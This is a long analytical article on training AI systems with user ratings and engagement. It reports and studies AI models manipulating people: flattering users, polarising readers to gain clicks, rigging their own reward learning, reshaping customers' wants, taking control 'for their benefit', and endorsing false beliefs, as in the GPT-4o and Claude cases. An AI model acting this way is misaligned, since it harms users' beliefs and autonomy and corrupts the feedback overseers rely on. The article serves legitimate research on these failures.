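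Many thumbs-ups also come at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and say good night. The predictor associates this warmth with approval, so a policy can raise its score by flattering users and saying goodbye. The team compared this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT. Han and colleagues similarly saw affectionate goodbyes when they optimised for hearts.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor can do well by recognising the activity without judging the reply. If romantic role-play has the higher ratio, a reply that turns an image request into flirtation could score higher than one that supplies a good image.

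Finally, the predictors gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier messages. A delighted user is likely to press thumbs-up after almost any reply, so mood helps predict the reaction but does little to show which of several replies is best.

Meta therefore used these two predictors only to help choose training examples. In this method, called rejection sampling, the highest-ranked of N candidate replies joins the training set if its score is high enough. The predictions served as additional scores in the ranking. This limits how far the model can move towards replies that exploit a predictor's errors, because it only imitates replies that existing models produce. The biases remain, because even a small advantage for flattery can determine which reply ranks first.

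Removing a bias from the reward may not remove it from the model's replies. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted every emoji from the text that the reward model saw, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the trained model's tendency to copy the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

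### The failure of version 12

The reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time on users' prompts, the highest rate of any version. Yet users who received version 12 were less active, and its win rate on internal prompts was only 43.7 per cent. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies whose scores were unreliable. They cite the failure as another reason not to train directly on user signals, though they do not report how much those signals contributed to it.

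They now treat a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning and aim for about 60. They write that later versions stayed within the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1 per cent on users' prompts and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did well. The gap between the two win rates is a better warning in these data, at 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. There was only one clear failure, so neither rule has been tested much.

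Meta noticed the problem because engagement fell. A version that raised engagement by making people dependent would have passed this check.

### Selection over a longer horizon

Nie and colleagues trained their models on one reply at a time, so the reinforcement learning had a very short horizon. But they judged each version by a week of user behaviour. That test can favour a version that happens to encourage a daily habit, even though no individual reply earned a reward for the next day's visit.

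Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A news recommender trained to predict clicks can become more accurate by modelling its readers better, or by making them more predictable, either by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. The researchers call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and they asked whether changing the training method could reveal it.

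One of their tests is a simple game in which an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. An agent trained to count only points from the current round should never cooperate, and agents trained in the ordinary way almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although each learner's own training still counted only the current round, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, because selection favoured those that were benefiting from their earlier cooperation.

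They also built a simulation of news readers. Seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and a reader's loyalty rose or fell with how well the top article matched their interests. In 20 trials, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than ordinary ones, and both the audience and its interests changed faster. Compared with ordinary recommenders of the same accuracy, these recommenders changed readers more above 60 per cent accuracy and less below it, so only fairly capable recommenders exploited the incentive.

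Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another, worked as a remedy in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. The researchers built the readers' susceptibility into the simulation, so the result is evidence about the training method, not about how real readers behave. Meta also had far fewer chances to select between versions, with only eight after launch. Still, a short training horizon offers less protection when developers choose between versions over a longer period.

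### A recommender that polarises its users

Some developers deliberately use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a whole series of recommendations. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines what such a system can gain by changing a person's opinions.

"User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems" uses the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues. One path runs from a recommendation to a click and then to reward. Another runs from a recommendation to the user's opinions, which the system cannot observe, and from there to later clicks and more reward. User tampering means increasing engagement through this second path. It differs from tampering with the reward function because the system changes the user but still counts clicks correctly.

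Most recommendations influence people a little, so the definition of user tampering compares a recommender with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations could not affect users' later preferences. The recommender exploits user tampering if the two would make different choices in at least one situation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender earns one point per click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on later left-wing articles rises, up to a limit of 75 per cent. Right-wing users likewise become more likely to click on right-wing articles after seeing left-wing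 ones.

A simplified calculation shows how annoying the user can increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user multiplies the chance of later clicks on left-wing articles by 1.1, an invented figure. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18, because the first seven raise the later click rate to its limit. With eight recommendations or fewer, showing only left-wing articles gets more clicks, but with nine or more, it is more effective to start with a right-wing article.

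The trained recommender learned such a strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the series it tested the user's politics, and in the second quarter it mostly recommended articles from the opposing side. In the second half it recommended articles the user now agreed with more strongly. It did this to both left-wing and right-wing users, including types of user that were not in its training. It did not do this to the centrist, whose preferences it could not change in the simulation.

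A simpler recommender, which chose at random for the first ten articles and then kept to the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that safer strategies can compete. But random choices also show people opposing articles, so the comparison doesn't show what a recommender would earn if it never polarised anyone. The simulation is also very small and uses a simplified rule for polarisation. It shows that an algorithm can discover tampering when tampering increases its reward, but not how often that would be the case with real people.

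### Harm beyond the person who clicks

Evidence from real feeds is less direct, because outside researchers can seldom see how a platform trained its system. But they can compare the posts the platform selects with the most recent ones. Milli and colleagues did this for 806 Twitter users in February 2023, collecting the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for each person and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged the posts in random order, not while using the feed normally.

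The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much posts in the chronological feed differed from one another. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents in posts | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see more such posts, all subjects | +0.06 |
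| Wish to see more such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

The people these posts attack do not supply the reward, because their reactions have no effect on whether a reader lingers. The ranking can place a post higher because it makes the reader angry with them.

The study recorded immediate reactions, and lasting changes are harder to find. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for its existing users had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to people continuing to follow accounts that the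 algorithm introduced to them. They found no significant effect on hostility between parties or on wellbeing. The experiment also does not show that the system had learned to change opinions because doing so increased engagement.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds during the eight weeks around the 2024 American election. Compared with a chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent afterwards. Users saw more animosity between the parties, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. Bluesky's users lean left, and eight weeks may be too short for habits to change.

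### When behaviour is good evidence

Behavioural signals are useful partly because they are plentiful. Users rarely press a heart or thumbs-up, but a company can record after every reply whether the user continued, even for people who never press feedback buttons. Behaviour can also correct what people say. A user may praise an assistant out of politeness and never use it again, or say in a survey that they want serious news and then read only about football.

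The studies partly support this case. Taking all topics together, participants in Milli and colleagues' study slightly preferred the posts that engagement ranking chose. Pinterest found useful differences between casual clicks and deeper actions. An action is most informative when it follows closely from the result that matters, as when a user keeps an edit, which Cursor counts. Minutes spent with a companion chatbot have no such connection to a good result.

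The case for using this behaviour as reward is weakest where people act on impulse. Participants in the Twitter study preferred the political posts in the chronological feed to those chosen by engagement ranking, although Twitter's own tests had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform. More data would not resolve this conflict, because even a model that perfectly predicted how long people spend on each post would predict long viewing times for some posts they would rather not see.

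Asking people what they want solves only part of the problem. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten posts each participant most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had judged. It contained less anger and hostility overall. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from having fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without giving readers more posts from their own side.

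Brady's team also tested a feed that reduced the influence of extremely active users and toxic posts. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. A platform can reduce this harm without making its service less pleasant, but if its income depends on time spent, it may still earn more from the engagement feed.

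## When the agent can change what the person wants

If the booking assistant has nudged a customer into loving package tours, checking the customer's five-star ratings for lies or pressure would find nothing wrong. Calling this harm requires saying whose wishes it went against, since the customer no longer has their earlier wishes. Common training methods don't address this question. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that they either treat one set of values as a permanent target or aim at whatever the user currently seems to prefer.

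### A decision process with changing wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts with an example in which Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than helping her eat well. Alice would then be content with the habits she had wanted to break.

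Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues define a version with many reward functions, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle \qquad\text{with}\qquad T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

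S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. Each θ in Θ is a possible cognitive state of the person, including their preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their judgement. R_θ is the score the person would give in that cognitive state. The rule T gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state together, so one action can change both the world and the person judging it.

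The definition doesn't specify which θ to use when judging the agent's behaviour. If one policy is best under every θ the person could reach, the choice makes no difference. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and a developer who picks an objective also chooses which version of the person's preferences to judge the agent by.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

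In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories makes him a believer by the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his ordinary outlook. Ordinary Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Bob the believer rates being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Each version also has views about how the system should treat the other. Ordinary Bob, for example, wants it to leave him alone even if he becomes a believer.

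If each step is a day and Bob starts with his ordinary outlook, the totals over ten days are:

| Who judges | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories daily |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob the believer | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is each day | 100 | 800 |
| Both versions, with equal weight | −450 | 0 |

Judging each day by Bob's outlook on that day gives the system a reason to accept one bad day in exchange for nine good ones, even though this standard seems fair because he is the one living through it. Over just three days, influencing Bob already scores 100, compared with 30 for not influencing him.

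A fixed mixture of the two versions does little better. It favours influence when the believer's share of the weight is above about 35 per cent, because believers in this example feel more strongly. If the believer's scores were 10 and −10 instead, the threshold would rise to about 85 per cent. The result therefore depends on comparing how strongly one person feels at two times, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists disagree about whether such comparisons make sense.

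A second story has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue, even on days when she will be tired. Many people would protect Bob and nudge Diana, or at least hesitate over her. An objective that uses only the numbers must treat them alike, so distinguishing them requires other information.

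### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose, testing them on several examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In that example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he lived as a poet he would dislike it.

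| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob, if he starts with his ordinary outlook | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influences him | Influences him |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Influences him |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the agent | Leaves him alone | Influences him |
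| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Influences him |
| Privileged reward | A version the developer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if their wants develop as they would have without the agent | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

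Final reward gives an agent the most freedom to influence people. Even with a single step, turning Bob into a believer scores 100, while leaving him alone scores 10. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles standard RLHF, in which raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

Under initial reward, the agent gains nothing by making the person a more generous judge, but it can hold them to wants they would have outgrown. If developers record Bob's wants while he is a believer, the agent will keep him one and bring him back if he loses interest. Recording his wants again later may not help, because the agent will have preserved the wants he reports. Derek is harmed in a different way, because the assistant serves his original ambition so well that it leaves him permanently unhappy.

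An objective based on what a person would have wanted without the assistant allows for ordinary growth. But Derek would have kept his ambition anyway, so an assistant with this objective would still push him into poetry.

An agent that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to influence people in ways that raise its reward only later, but some harmful influence raises reward immediately. In another example, clickbait earns a news recommender more reward at first but later leaves readers disillusioned. A longer horizon removes the incentive in this case, which according to Carroll and colleagues was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They also prove that a longer horizon can create an incentive to change what people want. If an agent can permanently change a person's wants, and the best average reward after the change is higher than any it could earn without it, then under real-time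 reward a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile for the agent.

The last two objectives in the table are the cautious ones. ParetoUD, where UD stands for unambiguous desirability, requires a policy π to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose one that no other passing policy improves on for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Ordinary Bob's objection is enough to protect him. By the same arithmetic, tired Diana's objection keeps her on the couch. A tutor could fail the test because a single possible version of the pupil would rather not study. Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing will often be the only policy that passes, and suggest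 that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

Several of these objectives also require developers to know how the person would have changed without the agent, and people often change their minds unprompted. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons came up repeatedly. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants had moved to simpler rules that used fewer facts about the patients, while others just varied. No AI system was trying to influence them, but if one had been, developers could not have told from the choices alone whether a change came from reflection, tiredness or the system.

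### Learning what someone wants while acting on it

The eight objectives assume that the agent already knows how each version of the person would judge its actions. A real agent has to find out, and it may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success is easier in banking, so the child expects a reward of 10 if the answer is banker and 1 if it is doctor. A booking assistant would be in a similar position if it could ask either of two spouses what sort of holiday the couple wanted.

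Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. The child can then choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask, and it asks the mother. Such a learning process is riggable. To define this exactly, let h be a complete record of actions and observations, ξ the agent's beliefs about its environment, and e(h) the average of the reward functions the agent considers possible after h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

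$$\sum_{h} P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\,e(h)$$

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. An agent with an unriggable process can't push the lesson in a preferred direction on average. In the child's case the sum is the banker reward function if it asks the mother and the doctor reward function if it asks the father, so the process fails the test.

A stronger condition requires the facts to settle what the agent should want, so that its actions can only reveal them. A process is uninfluenceable if there are probabilities P(R | μ), which depend only on the environment μ, such that

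$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

If the parents always agree, the child's process meets this condition, because asking either parent only reveals which answer they share.

A process can be unriggable and still open to influence. Suppose each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. Each parent has even odds of saying banking, so the child can't make that answer more likely by choosing whom to ask. But when the parents disagree, the child's career still depends on which one it asked. The outcome is worse in the paper's chess example, where a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays. The agent normally earns reward if it wins, but before the toss it can arrange to earn reward if its opponent wins instead. White's victory is the goal half the time either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier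 than winning.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The paper's main theorem is a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same average reward functions as some uninfluenceable one. In the coin-toss case, the equivalent uninfluenceable process defines the correct reward function as 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function when both parents would say banker, and as an equal mixture of the two when they would disagree. A child who has heard one parent say banker considers these cases equally likely, and the two reward functions average to the banker function. The theorem offers little protection in practice, because processes with the same averages lead to the same best behaviour. An agent with the equivalent process would still choose to lose at chess.

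Rigging can leave an agent with less reward whichever goal turns out to be right. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both careers, the child still asks her, because it expects a reward of 9 (10 minus 1) after asking her and only 1 after asking the father. The paper proves that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind, while any riggable process leads to one after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

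*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* also reports simulations on a small grid, where an agent could collect money or a stethoscope and could first ask a parent which one counted. In one version, both parents would have said doctor, but the agent avoided them and went straight for the money. Without asking, it treated each career as equally likely to be right, so it valued the money at 5, half of the full 10. It expected a total of 4.9, but its score by the parents' real wishes was −0.1. A booking assistant that suspects a customer wants a difficult trip has the same reason not to ask.

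The proposed remedy is for the agent to learn from what would have happened without it. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone will write in a letter an hour from now can write the letter itself. If its goal is instead what the person would have written had nobody switched it on, forging the letter achieves nothing. In an experiment where the parents answered at random, with even odds, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but earned 2.45 when scored by the mother's wishes, which the experiment treated as correct. The counterfactual agent, which used the remedy, walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0.

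However, developers have to specify the imaginary situation precisely in advance. The paper also warns that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so the remedy conflicts with the wish to correct an agent later. The remedy relies on what people would have wanted without the agent, so it has the same weakness as natural shifts reward, and the agent would still turn Derek into a poet.

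### Treating feedback as evidence

In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent acts on behalf of a person and is initially uncertain what that person's payoffs are (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*). The person's choices and ratings help the agent estimate those payoffs but are not the payoffs themselves, so the agent doesn't try to obtain good feedback.

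This removes the agent's simplest motive for pressuring people. Suppose the booking assistant thinks there is an even chance that a customer enjoyed a trip. Customers who enjoyed their trip give five stars 90 per cent of the time, and other customers 20 per cent. A five-star rating then raises the probability that the customer enjoyed the trip to 82 per cent. If the assistant had threatened to withhold the return tickets, nearly everyone would give five stars, and the probability would stay at 50 per cent. The assistant would gain nothing by forcing the rating and would lose useful information.

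The protection depends on the agent's model of how wants lead to feedback. An assistant that didn't know threats affect ratings would still read a five-star rating given out of fear as 82 per cent. Mistakes of this kind can persist. Suppose a fault in a subscription service records every request to cancel as a request to renew. The customer keeps trying to cancel, but the assistant sees repeated requests to renew. Its best available explanation is that the customer values the subscription, so it works to keep the customer subscribed. The customer's other behaviour won't correct the error if it gives no evidence of how much they like the service. Propaganda or a drug could have the same effect as this fault, by making people act against their own wants in some situations but not others.

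Even an accurate model may not be enough. *Human Control* (2023) describes an operator who has one of three preferences, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and an agent that considers two possibilities. In the one the agent thinks likelier, manipulation makes the operator report the next number up, with 2 becoming 0. In the other, the operator reports accurately whether or not the agent attempts manipulation. The agent's best policy in the assistance game is to manipulate the operator and then reverse the shift to recover the true preference. If the operator is in fact reporting accurately, the reversal gives the wrong preference every time.

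Finding a correct model is difficult. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* divides a person's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases. Someone who always books a window seat may love window seats and choose well, or hate them and choose as badly as possible. Both explanations predict the same bookings, and the paper shows that they are about equally simple, so developers can't tell which is right by collecting more observations or favouring the simpler explanation. People understand each other because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want, and developers would have to build such assumptions into an agent.

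The same ambiguity can give an agent a reason to override someone's wants. Suppose a customer would like a mountain trek, and the best trip the assistant can arrange is worth 0.5 to them. The assistant could instead make the customer want a package tour, which would be worth 1 by the new wants and 0.49 by the old ones. If the assistant assigns a 5 per cent probability to the new wants being the ones that count, changing the customer's wants has an expected value of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.49, or about 0.52. This is higher than the value of the trek whenever that probability is above roughly 2 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the paper argues that such opportunities are plausible because the agent can choose whichever new wants are easiest to satisfy.

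If the customer makes mistakes, the agent has a further reason to take over, because a perfectly rational version of the customer would achieve more of what the customer already wants. The agent's best strategy in an assistance game can therefore be to take control away from people for their own benefit.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preference to change from one round of the game to the next, and proves fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance in an adaptive setting. Tracking these changes does not determine which changes the agent should be allowed to cause.

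### Manipulation, teaching and persuasion

A rule against all influence would forbid help that people often want. They hire tutors and therapists to influence them, and they may not know what they like until they have tried it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning their own preferences. It argues that by modelling and influencing this learning, the robot can achieve better results with the person than the person would alone.

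One natural way to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence is by method. Teaching and honest persuasion give people reasons that they can check and reject, while deception and threats don't. This test rules out the false booking report and the withheld tickets. It is less useful when an assistant says only true things but chooses which ones to mention. A customer who hears only about the delayed treks and the punctual coach tours may end up wanting what suits the assistant.

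*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* offers a test based on results. It asks how much worse a person does, by their own reward function R, when they follow the policy π^a that the agent has induced instead of the best policy available:

$$\text{regret}=V_R^{*}-V_R^{\pi^{a}}$$

V is the expected total reward. An informative advertisement leads to low regret because it helps people buy what they already want, and a manipulative one leads to high regret. Applying the test requires knowing R, which behaviour alone can't reveal. The test also has no natural baseline. If someone is making mistakes and the agent doesn't correct them, the regret is high, so leaving the person alone counts as overriding their wants. An agent that took over all their decisions and made them well would pass. The paper concedes that its formalism does not yet capture ideas such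 as mental integrity or self-determination.

Another group of answers relies on what people would endorse. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that wants have several layers, from momentary urges through practical goals to a sense of identity and abstract values. It says developers should regulate how AI systems affect all of these over time, so that people's values remain coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in good evidence and protected from manipulation. Distinguishing the layers helps with Diana's case, since a nudge may go against her mood but serve the person she means to be. Requiring good evidence helps with Bob's, since his new outlook depends on false beliefs. Requiring only endorsement wouldn't help with Bob's case, because he may wholeheartedly endorse his conversion. The requirement that values be protected from manipulation still needs a separate account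 of what manipulation is.

None of these tests covers the agent's reason for promoting the change, which matters a great deal when people supply its reward. An agent rewarded for satisfaction gains by making people easier to satisfy, whereas a good mathematics teacher often makes pupils harder to satisfy, because they start to notice weak arguments. If the booking assistant promotes package tours only because they bring better ratings, the tours may still suit the customer. But the customer's later contentment is weak evidence that they do, because the assistant would have produced it either way. Evidence from outside the ratings would be more useful, such as what similar customers choose when the assistant has nothing to gain.

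*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* claims more broadly that even truthful advice that serves a person's intentions can erode their agency. The paper defines people as having agency if, in the future, they will still have several valuable goals to choose from and the ability to achieve them. An assistant that optimises for approval isn't rewarded for preserving goals the person isn't currently pursuing, and people with fewer and simpler goals are easier to please.

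The paper supports this with a simulation of a person who chooses 10,000 times among four options with the same average payoff. When the value the person placed on each option drifted at random, the person usually kept choosing all four. The researchers then added an adviser that recommended whichever option seemed most valuable and slightly raised its value to the person. Each nudge was only one two-hundredth the size of the random changes, yet a single option came to dominate. Random changes mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically add up to only about 100 times the size of one. But 10,000 nudges towards one option add up to 50 times the size of one random change, which is large enough to affect what the person chooses. An adviser that used only the person's original values also narrowed the choices, but by less.

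The person in the simulation earned considerably more reward with the adviser than without it, so satisfaction ratings would have improved. To call the outcome harmful, one has to value the lost options for their own sake. The simulation also assumes that each recommendation makes an option more attractive and that nothing, such as boredom or a friend's suggestion, counteracts this effect. It shows how a very small, steady influence could accumulate, but it isn't evidence that advice from existing systems has narrowed anyone's choices.

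The paper proposes scoring agency separately from reward and penalising the loss of any goal, so that gains on one goal can't easily compensate for losing another. In a further simulation, a fixed limit on how far the adviser could reduce an option's value kept more options in use, a result the paper calls trivial. Outside a simulation, someone would have to decide which goals deserve this protection, because a person may want help giving one up, such as gambling.

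## What deployed chatbots show

Companies rarely explain how users' ratings entered a chatbot's reward and what happened next, but OpenAI has done so for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. Its account also covers the decision to release the model.

### How several small changes produced a flatterer

To prepare an update, OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them in one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and recent data. One change added the reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

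Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect. The company did not disclose what the main signal measured or how much influence it had lost.

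The reweighting formula for RLHF shows, with invented figures, how separate tests could miss such a problem. Suppose a reference model flatters in 30 per cent of its answers, honest answers earn half a point more reward than flattering ones, and the optimisation strength is 10. Training then cuts flattery to 0.3 per cent of answers. Suppose also that each of three changes reduces the honest answers' lead by 0.2 points. Any one change raises flattery to 2 per cent, and any two raise it to 14 per cent. With all three, flattery earns the higher reward and appears in 54 per cent of answers. A team that tested each change alone would see only the rise to 2 per cent.

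### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before releasing a model, OpenAI ran automated tests on it, had experienced staff talk to it, checked its safety and gave it to a small number of users. The April model generally did well in the automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

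OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's written specification discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on harm by malicious users. Research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the process.

The trial with users could not make up for this, because it measured success by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A model trained partly to win thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not it gives better advice. The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not depend on users' ratings or behaviour. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

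The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when trials with users look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It did not promise to stop using ratings as reward. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

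OpenAI had little reason to invent a fault in its own training, but its account is weak evidence about how much the ratings contributed. The account was an early assessment of several changes made together, and OpenAI reported no experiment that removed only the ratings. It also gave no figures for harm to users. The update lasted less than a week, so it can't by itself explain a dependence that developed over months.

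### Which Claude conversations people approve of

The study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues covers ordinary use over a longer period, though its main sample of 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation test, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a person's. Being within one level is a lenient standard when there are only four, so the exact rates are less reliable than the large differences.

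The rates varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The figure was around 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs made up 0.076 per cent of the total. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily.

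Usually a user proposed a false belief, Claude endorsed it, and the user built on the endorsement. Claude seldom invented the belief itself. In some conversations it used words like "CONFIRMED" while treating technical glitches or chance meetings as proof that someone was following the user. A user who wants to hear that a suspicion is correct may well approve of such an answer.

Among over 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, potentially harmful ones received more thumbs-ups than average. The pattern held for all three kinds of distortion and across subjects, so it wasn't simply because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

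Approval depended heavily on whether the user recognised the harm. It was again above average when a transcript contained signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values.

Thumbs-down ratings can therefore discourage the harms that people notice soon enough to report. In the December sample, about 720 conversations (0.048 per cent) showed signs of adopted false beliefs, and about 270 (0.018 per cent) showed signs of regretted or misaligned actions. Users tended to reward the more common harm, the adoption of false beliefs. Both figures are probably too low, because many people never return to tell a chatbot what happened.

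These ratings can't show that people liked the distortion itself. Each rating covered the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. A user might press thumbs-up because Claude was patient for an hour, despite one piece of bad advice.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also grew during the period, even within the riskiest subjects. It grew fastest around June 2025, roughly when two new Claude models were released, but the rise took several months. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any one cause. Users may have become more willing to disclose personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models make fewer simple mistakes, users also submit fewer complaints about those mistakes, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones.

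### A reward model that was nearly indifferent

A company does not have to train directly on raw thumbs-ups, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers had a language model write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited harmful deference to the AI, for instance by asking what to do or whether a claim is true. They kept the 360 that most often drew disempowering answers from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and another model judged whether each answer supported the deference or, for example, directed the user back to their own values.

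Best-of-N selection with the preference model did not change the share of disempowering answers much. In terms of the covariance formula for best-of-N, these answers were about as common near the top of the model's ranking as elsewhere. For comparison, the researchers calculated results for two hypothetical reward models, one that always avoided disempowering answers when it could and one that always chose them. The real model's results were far from both.

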